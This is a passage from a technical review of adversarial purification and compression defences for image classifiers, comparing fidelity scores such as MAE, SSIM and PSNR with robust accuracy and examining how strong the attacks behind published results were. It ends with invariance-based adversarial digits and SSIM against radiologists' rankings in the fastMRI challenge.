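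A purifier may improve an image's SSIM while making its MSE worse. FreqPure's SSIM on CIFAR-10 was about 0.917 in MANI-Pure's test, well above the attacked images' 0.820. It was 0.918 in CMAP's test, where its MSE was higher than the maximum the attack could cause, assuming a 0-to-1 scale. Cleaning the smooth areas raises SSIM so much that the overall score can improve even if the purifier adds larger errors that SSIM penalizes less.

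A paper that reports fidelity without this baseline therefore omits the most informative comparison. A purifier that scores worse than the attacked image may still help the classifier, as Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser did under oblivious attack, but its score can't be used as evidence that it removed the attack.

### The attacked image as a reference

Because a deployed purifier doesn't have the clean image, CMAP compares its output with the submitted picture at every step of its search. With f for the generator, z₁ to z_K for the noise inputs and x′ for the submitted image, Zhang and colleagues minimize

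$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\,\|f(z_i)-x'\|_1-\alpha\,\mathrm{SSIM}\big(f(z_i),x'\big)\Big]+\beta L_d$$

The first term, labeled MAE, penalizes absolute pixel error. The second, weighted by α, rewards high SSIM. The last term, L_d, weighted by β, grows as the average and spread of the noise inputs move away from those of the generator's training noise.

If x′ is an attacked image, the first two terms are optimal when the generator reproduces it exactly, since the pixel error is then 0 and SSIM is 1. The clean image scores worse on both because it differs from the attacked one. Minimizing these terms completely would therefore reproduce the perturbation, so CMAP works only if the generator reproduces the subject of the picture before the perturbation, or can't reproduce the perturbation at all.

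Zhang and colleagues observed this limit when they set β to 0. Robust accuracy rose during the search, peaked and then dropped considerably. They explain that if the search runs for too many steps, it fits the adversarial noise and brings the output closer to the attacked image. With β at 0.0005, accuracy stayed stable because L_d keeps the noise inputs similar to the noise from which the generator makes ordinary pictures. A β ten times larger prevented the search from matching the picture well enough and lowered both standard and robust accuracy.

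They also prove that their objective, plus a constant, limits the output's distance from the clean image. The core of the proof is the triangle inequality, which in terms of MAE reads

$$\mathrm{MAE}(\text{output},\text{clean})\le \mathrm{MAE}(\text{output},\text{attacked})+\epsilon$$

This guarantees some fidelity, because an output within 3 levels of an image attacked at ε = 8 is within 11 levels of the original. But the attacked image also satisfies the inequality, so the guarantee does not rule out the wrong label.

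Zhang and colleagues varied α, CMAP's SSIM weight, on CIFAR-10 and kept the other settings fixed. A higher α makes the search put more emphasis on matching the submitted image's structure.

| Weight of SSIM (α) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 81.2% | 85.8% | 88.7% | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 73.5% | 75.1% | 74.6% | 68.4% | 63.7% |

Increasing α from 1 to 10 raised standard accuracy by nearly 5 points and lowered accuracy under PGD by more than 11. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a large α gives too little weight to pixel error and makes the method generalize less well to both clean and attacked images. But standard accuracy is higher at 10 than at their chosen setting of 2, which doesn't fit that account well. A simpler explanation is that copying the submitted image more closely helps when the image is clean and hurts when it contains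 an attack. They also found that SSIM speeds up the search, so a larger weight may act like extra steps. They did not report how much of the perturbation remained at each weight, which would test this explanation.

The same problem appears in the scores for a second purifier, the one-step method in *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025). *DBLP* compares the purifier's output with both the clean and the attacked image, and treats closeness to either as a sign of visual quality. The output was slightly closer to the attacked image on every score, with a PSNR of 26.17 dB against the attacked image and 26.03 dB against the clean one, and an SSIM of 0.776 for the attacked image and 0.766 for the clean one.

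Simple algebra shows why this should worry a defender. Let δ be the perturbation, and write the output's difference from the clean image as cδ + p, where p is perpendicular to δ and c is the share of the perturbation that remains. The output's squared distance is c²‖δ‖² + ‖p‖² from the clean image and (1 − c)²‖δ‖² + ‖p‖² from the attacked image. The output is therefore closer to the attacked image exactly when more than half of the perturbation remains (c > 1/2).

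If DBLP's average PSNRs behaved like those of a single picture, more than half of the perturbation would have remained, and about two-thirds or more at DBLP's default budget of 4/255. This estimate is rough because the PSNR gap is only 0.14 dB and an average can hide large differences between pictures. It is also hard to reconcile with DBLP's high accuracy, unless the purifier's other changes counteract the attack, as happened with Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser.

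### Where fidelity and accuracy rise together

DBLP also provides the clearest evidence that fidelity can help. Its denoiser uses an edge map, a line drawing of the outlines in the submitted picture, as a guide to what to preserve. The full version combines edge maps made at several scales. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah removed or simplified this guide and left the rest of the method unchanged.

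| Guide | SSIM | LPIPS | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.741 | 0.139 | 74.2% |
| Ordinary edge map | 0.743 | 0.117 | 74.8% |
| Edge maps at several scales | 0.766 | 0.101 | 75.6% |

Both fidelity scores improve with each step, and robust accuracy also rises, though by only 1.4 points in total. Outlines help a classifier recognise an object and are hard to change with a small perturbation, so copying them from the submitted picture restores useful content with little of the attack. By contrast, increasing CMAP's SSIM weight rewards matching everything in the submitted picture, including the perturbation. These opposite results are compatible if robustness depends on which details a purifier preserves.

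OSCP also uses an edge map, and Lei and colleagues report that it beat DiffPure on both fidelity and accuracy. Against Diff-PGD, an adaptive attack designed for diffusion purifiers, with ε at 8/255, ResNet-50 was 59.0% accurate with OSCP and 53.8% with DiffPure. ViT-B/16, a transformer classifier, was 34.1% accurate with OSCP and 16.6% with DiffPure. OSCP's SSIM was 0.734 and DiffPure's was 0.716.

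The settings behind these results don't match, though. Lei and colleagues ran DiffPure at t* = 250 when they measured fidelity and at t* = 100 when they measured accuracy under Diff-PGD, while OSCP used 250 in both tests. DiffPure at 100 would probably have preserved the pictures better, perhaps better than OSCP. OSCP kept slightly more of the picture at equal noise and was more robust at unequal noise, which is weaker evidence that the two advantages go together than a test at matching settings would give. DBLP's comparison has a similar problem. Its fidelity scores for DiffPure and OSCP match those from Lei and colleagues to the last digit, so they probably come from the earlier experiment rather than a new test on DBLP's own images.

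MANI-Pure contrasts most directly with CMAP. It adds more noise to the frequency bands where the submitted image is weak, on the grounds that attacks do the most damage there, and then denoises with FreqPure. In the CIFAR-10 tests with CLIP ViT-L/14, MANI-Pure ranked first on SSIM, LPIPS, standard accuracy and accuracy under PGD, followed each time by FreqPure, DiffPure and GNSP (which Huang, Wu and colleagues call REAP). The rank correlation between each fidelity score and robust accuracy is therefore +1.0.

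Three of these purifiers also appear in CMAP's CIFAR-10 results.

| Purifier | SSIM: CMAP's test | MANI-Pure's test | Standard accuracy: CMAP's test | MANI-Pure's test | Accuracy under PGD: CMAP's test | MANI-Pure's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqPure | 0.918 | 0.917 | 94.0% | 91.8% | 45.0% | 90.2% |
| DiffPure | 0.806 | 0.834 | 90.3% | 86.5% | 48.3% | 85.6% |
| GNSP | 0.716 | 0.804 | 90.4% | 81.5% | 55.9% | 79.7% |

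Both tests rank the three purifiers in the same order by SSIM but in opposite orders by robust accuracy. The two groups therefore agree on which purifier preserves images best, and they disagree about whether fidelity goes with robustness because their robustness rankings differ.

### How much depends on the attack

PGD barely affected the purified images in MANI-Pure's test, where FreqPure's accuracy fell only 1.6 points from its standard accuracy, compared with 49 points in CMAP's test. When an attack does so little, robust accuracy is nearly the same as standard accuracy, and a purifier that preserves the picture will do well on both. The perfect agreement between SSIM and robust accuracy therefore mostly reflects the earlier finding that fidelity is a fair guide to standard accuracy.

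Huang, Wu and colleagues ran PGD for 10 steps to keep the computation manageable, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran it for 200. The two groups also used different classifiers, so the number of steps may not explain the whole gap. Measured accuracy also depends on how the attack computes gradients. When Zhang and colleagues tested FreqPure with the same classifier and budget, its accuracy was 45.0% under PGD and 86.5% under BPDA, an attack that replaces a difficult gradient with an approximation.

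Every such figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may find errors that this one missed. The lowest result from any valid attack is therefore the most informative, so 45.0% is a more useful figure than 86.5% for FreqPure with CMAP's classifier.

Re-tests by rival groups partly check the published figures, and some of the results differ widely. Lei and colleagues list DiffPure at 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, with a ResNet-50 classifier and ε at 4/255. The DBLP paper lists it at 42.9% under PGD with the same classifier and ε. Lei and colleagues define their standard attacks by the classifier's loss alone and test an adaptive attack separately, so the 73.0% probably comes from an attack that ignored the purifier. DBLP's own accuracy with ResNet-50 at 8/255 was 74.2% under 200 steps of PGD, but 63.0% under 10 steps of Diff-PGD.

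The same caution applies to CMAP's figures. An exact attack would have to compute gradients through the whole search, which takes 200 steps on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues approximated those gradients by adding noise to the image and simulating its removal. They chose a noise setting that balanced the attack's success rates on the bare classifier and the defended system. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against the defended system 23.8% of the time at that setting, but 28.0% at a nearby one. They acknowledge that standard attacks may not fully exploit their design and leave further attacks to future work.

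They also designed an attack for CMAP, which searches for generator noise inputs that produce images the classifier gets wrong. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy to 68%, below the 74.6% under PGD. On ImageNet-100 it reduced accuracy only to 47%, compared with 39.9% under PGD. An attack built with full knowledge of a defence should normally do at least as well as a general one, so the ImageNet-100 result suggests that this attack was not a strong test.

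Another warning sign is that CMAP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack rose from 78.7% at ε = 8/255 to 80.7% at ε = 16/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use the smaller perturbation. Random variation could explain a difference of 2 points, but doubling the budget should have made the attack clearly more effective. AutoAttack evidently missed many perturbations that would have worked, since PGD reduced accuracy to 64.5% at the same budget.

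If a stronger attack reduced CMAP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 below that of the other three purifiers, the correlation between fidelity by MSE and robust accuracy would change from −1.0 to +0.2. Without CMAP, all three fidelity scores still rank FreqPure, DiffPure and GNSP in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy under the 200-step PGD attack. With three methods, an exact reversal would happen by chance one time in six.

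## Compression defences and the difference between close and realistic output

Strong attacks on diffusion purifiers take so long to run that researchers often settle for weaker ones. Learned image compressors are much faster to test. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) report that Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier takes over an hour to process 100 images, while a compressor called CRDR takes 1.5 seconds. CRDR and a similar compressor, MRIC, also have a setting that makes the output either closer to the original or more realistic, so researchers can change only that setting and measure the effect on robust accuracy.

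### How compression removes a perturbation

JPEG represents each small block of a picture as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. A perturbation too weak to change any rounded value disappears. An earlier paper from the same group, *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), notes that even fairly light JPEG compression (quality 75) made classifiers more robust. But an attacker who follows gradients through the compression can find perturbations that survive it.

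Learned compressors use neural networks in place of the fixed wave patterns. An encoder turns the picture into an array of numbers, which the compressor rounds, and a decoder builds a new picture from the rounded numbers. Training usually minimizes

$$R + \lambda D$$

where R is the number of bits needed to store the rounded numbers, D is the distortion (typically MSE) and λ sets the balance between them. A defence doesn't need to store the file, only to pass each picture through the encoder and decoder.

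When images are compressed to few bits, many different pictures share the same code. If a clean image and its attacked version share a code, the decoder produces the same output for both and the attack has no effect. However, the code no longer determines which picture went in. *Multi-Realism Image Compression with a Conditional Generator* (Agustsson, Minnen and colleagues, 2022) explains that the output with the lowest MSE is then the average of all the pictures that share the code, which is blurry. A decoder can instead produce one sharp picture with plausible texture, but its MSE is usually higher.

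Agustsson and colleagues built MRIC to produce either close or realistic output. During training, a second network learns to tell reconstructions from real photographs, and the decoder is rewarded when that network mistakes its reconstructions for photographs. A realism weight, β, controls how much this reward counts. From the same stored bits, the decoder produces a low-MSE image at β = 0 and adds sharp detail at β = 2.56. In one example, the sharper version's PSNR was 1.1 dB lower, which means its MSE was about 29% higher. *Controlling Rate, Distortion, and Realism* (Iwai, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2024) presents CRDR, which adds a second setting to control the bit rate.

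### One pixel with two possible values

An example with a single pixel shows why closeness and realism conflict. Suppose the pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compression has destroyed all information about which it was, but the decoder must still output a value.

| Output | Expected MSE | Expected MAE | Chance of telling output from real pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 100% |
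| Always 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0 or 1 at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, always answering 0.5 gives the lowest MSE, but no real pixel has that value. Choosing randomly between 0 and 1 doubles the MSE but produces output that is indistinguishable from real pixels. MAE is 0.5 in both cases, as it is for any output a between 0 and 1, because the error is a when the pixel is 0 and 1 − a when it is 1, which averages 0.5.

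MAE doesn't separate blur from realism even when the odds are uneven. If the pixel is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, outputting the average value, q, gives an expected MAE of 2q(1 − q), and so does a random draw with the right odds. MAE is lowest when the decoder always outputs the more likely value, which is a real pixel value, but then the rarer value never appears.

The last column of the table assumes an ideal observer who sees one value, equally likely to be real or the decoder's. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, use this kind of test to define perceptual quality. The observer's chance of success is

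$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{TV}(p_X, p_{\hat X})$$

where the total variation distance, d_TV, is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities of each value in real pictures, p_X, and in the outputs. Always answering 1 uses only a real value but still fails half of this test, because the outputs as a group contain no zeros.

### The trade-off in general

Blau and Michaeli then ask how realistic an algorithm's outputs can be if their average distortion must stay below some limit D:

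$$P(D) = \min\; d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)] \le D$$

Here Δ is any score that compares an output with its original, including one based on SSIM, and d is a distance between the two distributions. "The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff" proves that P(D) never rises as D grows, and that the curve is convex for most common distances. The curve is therefore steepest near the lowest possible distortion, where a small gain in fidelity can mean a large loss of realism.

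P(D) never rises as the distortion limit loosens, because a looser limit only adds options. Choosing a better distortion score can't generally remove the conflict between low distortion and realism. When the original can't be recovered exactly and a single method minimizes the distortion, that method may happen to produce realistic outputs for one kind of picture and damage, but an arbitrarily small change to either can break the match between its outputs and real pictures. Blau and Michaeli found the conflict milder for scores that capture similarity of content. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) likewise notes that its strength depends on the measures of distortion and realism.

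Perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum MSE, a loss of 3 dB in PSNR. An algorithm can always stay within this limit by drawing at random from the originals that could have produced the damaged picture, in proportion to their probability. In the one-pixel example, the MSE exactly doubles, from 0.25 for the average to 0.5 for the random draw.

The theorem limits the best possible algorithms, so a poor one can still improve on both distortion and perceptual quality. Blau and Michaeli tested 16 algorithms for enlarging small pictures and found none with both very low distortion and very good perceptual quality. Among the algorithms closest to achieving both, lower distortion went with less natural pictures. Among those further away, both could improve together. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how this theory extends to compression, where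 the number of bits becomes a third quantity in the trade-off.

### Realism and robust accuracy

Räber and colleagues put compressors in front of standard ImageNet classifiers and compared three pairs, each with one compressor whose output is less realistic and one whose output is more realistic. Two of the pairs are MRIC and CRDR, each run at two β settings. The third pairs Hyperprior, trained for low distortion, with HiFiC, trained for realism. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 classifier. Each accuracy under attack is the lowest from their main set of attacks, though longer runs of PGD reduced CRDR's accuracy further.

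| Pair (less realistic / more realistic) | No attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 78.7% / 61.5% | 1.0% / 11.8% | 0.0% / 6.7% | 0.0% / 1.8% |
| CRDR | 46.0% / 61.7% | 16.3% / 34.5% | 8.6% / 21.2% | 3.0% / 8.0% |
| MRIC | 52.8% / 63.1% | 26.7% / 39.0% | 12.2% / 21.1% | 2.9% / 6.4% |

At a budget of 4/255, the less realistic versions were 10.8, 18.2 and 12.3 points less accurate than the more realistic ones. The gaps shrink at larger budgets as accuracy approaches zero for every compressor. With ViT-B/16, the more realistic version was also more accurate in both pairs tested.

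The first pair, Hyperprior and HiFiC, is the weakest evidence for realism. Hyperprior ran at a high quality setting and HiFiC with its "low" weights, so the two probably differed greatly in how much detail they discarded. Hyperprior's standard accuracy was within two points of the undefended classifier's 80.6%, which suggests that it changed the images very little. It may have failed as a defence because it preserved the perturbation too faithfully, as the tensor ring did in Lin and colleagues' test.

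In the other two pairs, the more realistic version was already more accurate without an attack, by 15.7 points for CRDR and 10.3 for MRIC. The attack at 4/255 lowered accuracy by 29.7 points for the less realistic CRDR and 27.2 for the more realistic one, so most of the 18.2-point gap under attack existed beforehand. However, the more realistic version kept 56% of its standard accuracy and the other kept 35%, which suggests some benefit beyond making unattacked images easier to classify. Räber and colleagues' explanation for both effects is that classifiers learn from natural photographs, so blur and compression artefacts give them inputs unlike anything in their training.

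Realism also does not predict how different compressors rank as defences. At 4/255, HiFiC reached 11.8%, which was lower than the less realistic versions of both CRDR and MRIC, and lower than the 16.4% of ELIC, another compressor trained for low distortion. When Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 classifiers already trained to resist attacks, both standard and robust accuracy fell for every classifier. Robust accuracy at 4/255 fell by between 4 and 6 points.

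### Whether weak attacks explain the result

Most of the PGD attacks behind these figures used only 10 steps. Räber and colleagues ran longer attacks against CRDR on 5,000 images at 4/255.

| PGD steps | Less realistic | More realistic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 19.9 points |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 13.9 points |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 12.6 points |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 11.5 points |

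Longer attacks removed nearly half of the realistic version's robust accuracy and over 40% of the gap between the two versions. The figures had almost stopped falling by 400 steps, and the realistic version was still two and a half times as accurate as the other version.

A gradient attack can also fail because a defence gives it misleading gradients, a problem known as gradient masking. This happened with Hyperprior, whose accuracy at 4/255 was still 78.9% after 400 steps of PGD. Replacing the compressor's gradients with random numbers made no real difference. When Räber and colleagues trained a U-net to imitate Hyperprior and used the U-net's gradients instead, accuracy fell to 1.0%. Repeated JPEG compression had a similar weakness. With fifty passes, accuracy at 8/255 was 67.9% when the attack followed gradients through all of them, but only 7.1% when it used the gradients of a single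 pass.

CRDR did not collapse in this way. At 4/255, the true gradients worked better against it than the imitation did. Another attack used gradients from CRDR at a different realism setting, but at 8/255 this only reduced the realistic version's accuracy from 23.9% to 21.2%. Räber and colleagues also measured how irregularly the loss varied around attacked images, since an irregular loss surface can mislead a gradient attack. The standard deviation was 0.054 for the classifier alone, 0.334 with the less realistic CRDR and 0.316 with the more realistic one.

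This is good evidence that realism doesn't add to gradient masking, but weaker evidence that the robust accuracies are correct. Both versions of CRDR made the loss much more irregular than it was for the bare classifier, and Räber and colleagues acknowledge that standard PGD doesn't fully overcome CRDR's masking. They didn't try the borrowed gradients in a 400-step attack, and they tested MRIC only with PGD attacks. The comparison between versions is therefore more reliable than individual accuracies such as the 34.5% that the longer attack reduced to 19.2%.

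### How far the paired outputs differed in fidelity

Räber and colleagues give no MAE, PSNR or SSIM for the pairs. They describe distortion and realism only by the training settings that control them. The 1.1 dB drop in MRIC's PSNR is a rough guide to the difference within a pair, because it comes from the same two values of β, but it is for a single picture. If that drop is typical, the version that was more accurate both with and without an attack had about 29% more squared error.

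They also found that robust accuracy rose steadily with realism but was highest at an intermediate level of distortion. The perturbation survived when there was too little distortion, and the subject of the picture was lost when there was too much. The best level of distortion increased with realism. Choosing the compressor with the lowest MAE would therefore miss the best setting.

In both MRIC and CRDR, however, the realism weight β also multiplies an LPIPS term, which measures fidelity rather than realism. A higher β therefore also trains the decoder to match the original more closely in a neural network's features. The more realistic decoders may have helped the classifier because they preserved the features it uses, much as Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser did under oblivious attack. Varying only the reward for fooling the second network would separate the two explanations. The results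 show that a higher pixel error can accompany better robust accuracy, but they do not establish that realism is the cause.

### Adding classification to the trade-off

Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, added a classifier to Blau and Michaeli's theory. They study the lowest error rate that a fixed classifier can have on restored pictures from two classes, given separate limits on the average distortion and on d, the distance between the distributions of restored and natural pictures. They prove that loosening either limit never raises this error rate and that, under the same condition on d as before, the error rate is convex in the two limits.

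The one-pixel example shows how realism can reduce accuracy. Suppose the pixel is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, its value is its class, and the classifier chooses class 1 for anything above 0.5. If the decoder always outputs the average, 0.7, the classifier is wrong 30% of the time. A perfectly realistic decoder must output 0 in 30% of cases, but it has no information about when the pixel is 0, so the error rate rises to 42%. The unrealistic output also has a lower MSE.

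Liu and colleagues' theorem may be compatible with the results for CRDR and MRIC, even though realism and accuracy rose together there. The pixel classifier handles an in-between value well, whereas a classifier trained on sharp photographs may handle a blurred one badly. The theorem also describes the best possible restoration method, and real compressors may be far enough from it to improve on several measures at once. Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed kind of damage to the picture. An adaptive attacker chooses the damage after studying the defence, so the theorem doesn't directly cover robust accuracy.

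The theorem also does not prove that every gain in realism must reduce classification accuracy. It shows that the error rate never rises as the realism requirement is loosened, but the rate could stay flat. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception-Classification Tradeoff* (2023) claims a strict trade-off once the transmission rate is included. Experiments on handwritten digits and house numbers in *Task-Oriented Lossy Compression with Data, Perception, and Classification Constraints* (2024) suggest that the conflict also depends on distortion. With no penalty on distortion, realism and classification did not conflict at a given bit rate. Among compressors with the same MSE, better realism went with worse classification.

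Liu and colleagues recommend training restoration methods on classification error when the goal is recognition. For a purifier, the training would have to include adaptive attacks, since Liao and colleagues trained their denoiser on the classifier's responses and accuracy still fell to 0% under such attacks.

### Realistic pictures with invented detail

A realistic output can differ completely from the original. Blau and Michaeli point out that an algorithm could achieve perfect perceptual quality by ignoring its input and returning random natural images. Agustsson and colleagues designed MRIC's adjustable β partly because users of realistic compressors can't tell which details were in the original and which the decoder added. Invented leaf texture is usually harmless, but an invented number plate or an invented structure in a medical scan could mislead people who rely on the image.

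An attacker can exploit this freedom. Räber and colleagues found that attacks on the more realistic version of CRDR changed the texture that the decoder generated, but the outputs still looked realistic to people. At 16/255, 400 steps of PGD reduced this version's accuracy to 1.3%. Realistic output is therefore not evidence that the purifier has removed the attack.

The usual score for realism, the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), can't show whether a particular output is faithful either. It compares the features of large sets of outputs and real photographs, without matching each output to its own original. If a purifier swapped its outputs for a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, the FID would stay the same, while MAE and SSIM would normally worsen.

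## Small pixel changes that alter what a picture shows

MAE and SSIM can also miss a change of content when the part that matters is small. For example, a purifier can restore nearly the whole picture but get a road sign wrong. Researchers have rarely checked the content of purified images, so the best evidence on this failure comes from altered handwritten digits and medical scans.

### How averaging hides a local error

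Suppose a purifier restores a 224 × 224 picture perfectly except for one 10 × 10 patch, where every value is off by 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. The MAE is then

$$\frac{10 \times 10 \times 0.5}{224 \times 224} = \frac{50}{50{,}176} \approx 0.001$$

Suppose a defended image, with values scaled from 0 to 1, is wrong by 0.5 throughout a patch covering 0.2% of its pixels. An error of 0.5 turns mid-grey into black or white, and the patch is big enough to hold a distant road sign. Yet the MAE over the whole image is only 0.001, about a quarter of one level out of 255 and about a thirtieth of the MAE of an attack that moves every value by 8/255. The patch has a larger effect on MSE, which is 0.0005, about half the MSE of the same attack.

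The patch also barely lowers mean SSIM. An 11 × 11 window fits inside the picture at 45,796 positions and overlaps the patch at 400 of them. Even if SSIM fell from 1 to 0 at all 400, the mean would still be 0.991.

Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, make a similar calculation for brain scans. Let f be the share of the scan that a lesion occupies, and r the MSE inside the lesion divided by the MSE elsewhere. Compared with a scan that has the background error everywhere, PSNR falls by

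$$10 \log_{10}\big[1 + f(r-1)\big]$$

With r at 100, erasing a 100 mm³ infarct (tissue killed by a blocked blood vessel) lowers PSNR by only about 0.03 dB, and erasing a 5 mm³ microbleed lowers it by less than 0.002 dB. These figures come from the formula, not from real reconstructions, so they show that such an error can go unnoticed but not how often it does.

### Digits that people relabel

An ordinary adversarial image changes the classifier's answer while people still see the same thing. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the opposite case, in which people give the altered picture a new label but the classifier keeps the old one. They call this an invariance-based adversarial example. If f(x) is the classifier's label for a picture x and O(x) is the label people give it, the altered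 picture x* satisfies

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \neq O(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \epsilon$$

People must also still be able to read x* as a digit, so a meaningless smudge does not count.

The experiments used MNIST because it was the only vision task on which classifiers had become robust to large perturbations. One method changes as few pixels as possible. To alter an 8, a program rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training images of other digits, then picks the one closest to the 8. It marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the full range and groups them into clusters. Changing some clusters might turn the 8 into a 3, while changing others only thickens a stroke, so the program tries every combination. It then uses a generative model to pick the result that looks most like a real digit.

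A simpler method blends the original towards a digit of another class as far as possible while changing each pixel by no more than 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced this limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who labelled the digit agreed on a new label. The unaltered digits were easy to label. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100 of them, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

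| Limit on the change | Relabelled, automatic method | Relabelled, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| As few pixels as possible | 55% | not reported |
| 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 88% |

The 55% may be slightly off, because the counts that Tramèr and colleagues give for the 100 few-pixel images add up to 107.

They report no MAE or SSIM, but the number of changed pixels limits the MAE. Successful few-pixel alterations changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average, so their average MAE was at most 0.033. An attack that moves every pixel by 8/255 has a similar MAE, 0.031, but would leave the digit readable. SSIM would probably detect the change better here than in the patch example, because its window covers much of such a small picture and because SSIM heavily penalizes changes to a black background.

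### Why robust classifiers keep the old label

Tramèr and colleagues tested several classifiers on the digits that people had relabelled. The table compares these results with robust accuracy under ordinary attacks, where the original label is still correct. Binary-ABS and ℓ0 Sparse are earlier defences, and ℓ0 Sparse was designed to withstand changes to a few pixels.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy, up to 25 pixels changed | Agreement with people, few-pixel digits | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.3 |
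|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| Trained against PGD at ε = 0.3 | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% |

Every defended classifier agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. At ε = 0.3, the two most robust classifiers never agreed with people. That column covers only 21 digits, so small differences in it mean little, but the few-pixel column covers 55 and shows the same trend.

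Training against PGD teaches a classifier to give the original label to every picture within the perturbation budget, which works only if all those pictures still show the same thing. If the budget is larger than the smallest change that would make people relabel a picture, the classifier learns the wrong label for some altered versions of it. With a smaller budget, a harmless change that exceeds the budget may still fool the classifier. No single budget avoids both errors when some harmless changes are larger than some changes of content, as often happens when change is measured by pixel distance.

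Tramèr and colleagues also trained classifiers with perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.4. Those trained with larger budgets were more robust to PGD but agreed less with people on the relabelled digits. Rotating and shifting the training images improved agreement, but the classifiers trained with large budgets still agreed with people less than an undefended one did.

A proof of robustness doesn't solve this problem. One classifier was proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, the match was 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right after the change.

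A better distance measure could reduce the conflict, but a perfect one would be very hard to build. Under a perfect measure, every picture with the same content as the original would be closer to it than any picture with different content. Such a measure would make it possible to classify pictures perfectly by comparing each one with a single example of every class. Tramèr and colleagues use this to prove that building the measure is as hard as solving the classification task. Their proof covers any distance measure, including one based on SSIM.

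These experiments tested classifiers, but purifiers that remove small changes could fail in the same way. If someone alters a 3 so that people read it as a 5, a purifier might restore the 3. The output would then have a very low MAE and a very high SSIM against the original 3, even though people read the submitted picture as a 5.

### Photographs

There is less evidence for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise to another copy so that both images were the same L2 distance from the original. The noisy copy still shows a goldfinch. The pineapple image would have a lower MAE than the noisy copy, provided the pineapple fills less than about 60% of the picture, because for a given L2 distance MAE is higher when the error is spread out.

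In work by Co and colleagues, a pattern with a budget of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. None of this shows that people often relabel photographs after a change of 8/255. However, the 8/255 budget limits only the attacker, and diffusion purifiers can move a picture further from the original than the attack did.

### Radiologists and SSIM in the fastMRI challenge

Medical imaging is a more direct test of whether SSIM detects changes in content, because radiologists know which details matter. The evidence comes from work on reconstructing and denoising scans, with no attacker involved. MRI scans are slow because the scanner collects its measurements line by line. Researchers try to shorten them by collecting fewer lines and training a neural network to reconstruct the picture, but the network may fill the gaps with structures that aren't in the patient's body.

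*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to reconstruct brain scans. The organizers removed most of the measurements from 894 complete scans and kept the full versions as references. One track kept about a quarter of the measurements (4×) and another about an eighth (8×). A third, the Transfer track, also kept about a quarter, but its scans came from manufacturers whose scanners had supplied no training data.

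The three finalists in each track were chosen by their SSIM against the full scan. Six radiologists then ranked the finalists on six cases per track, judging how well each reconstruction showed the disease or other abnormality. They could see the full scan but did not know which team had made each reconstruction.

| Track | Team | Average SSIM | Average rank from radiologists (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
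| 4× | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 |
| 4× | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 |
| 4× | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 |
| 8× | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 |
| 8× | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 |
| 8× | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 |
| Transfer | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 |
| Transfer | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 |
| Transfer | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 |

In every track, the method with the highest SSIM was also the one the radiologists ranked best. In 16 of the 18 individual cases, the reconstruction with the highest SSIM also received the best rank. This strongly supports using SSIM to find the best of several similar methods, though Muckley and colleagues saw much the same pattern with PSNR. They do not mention MAE.

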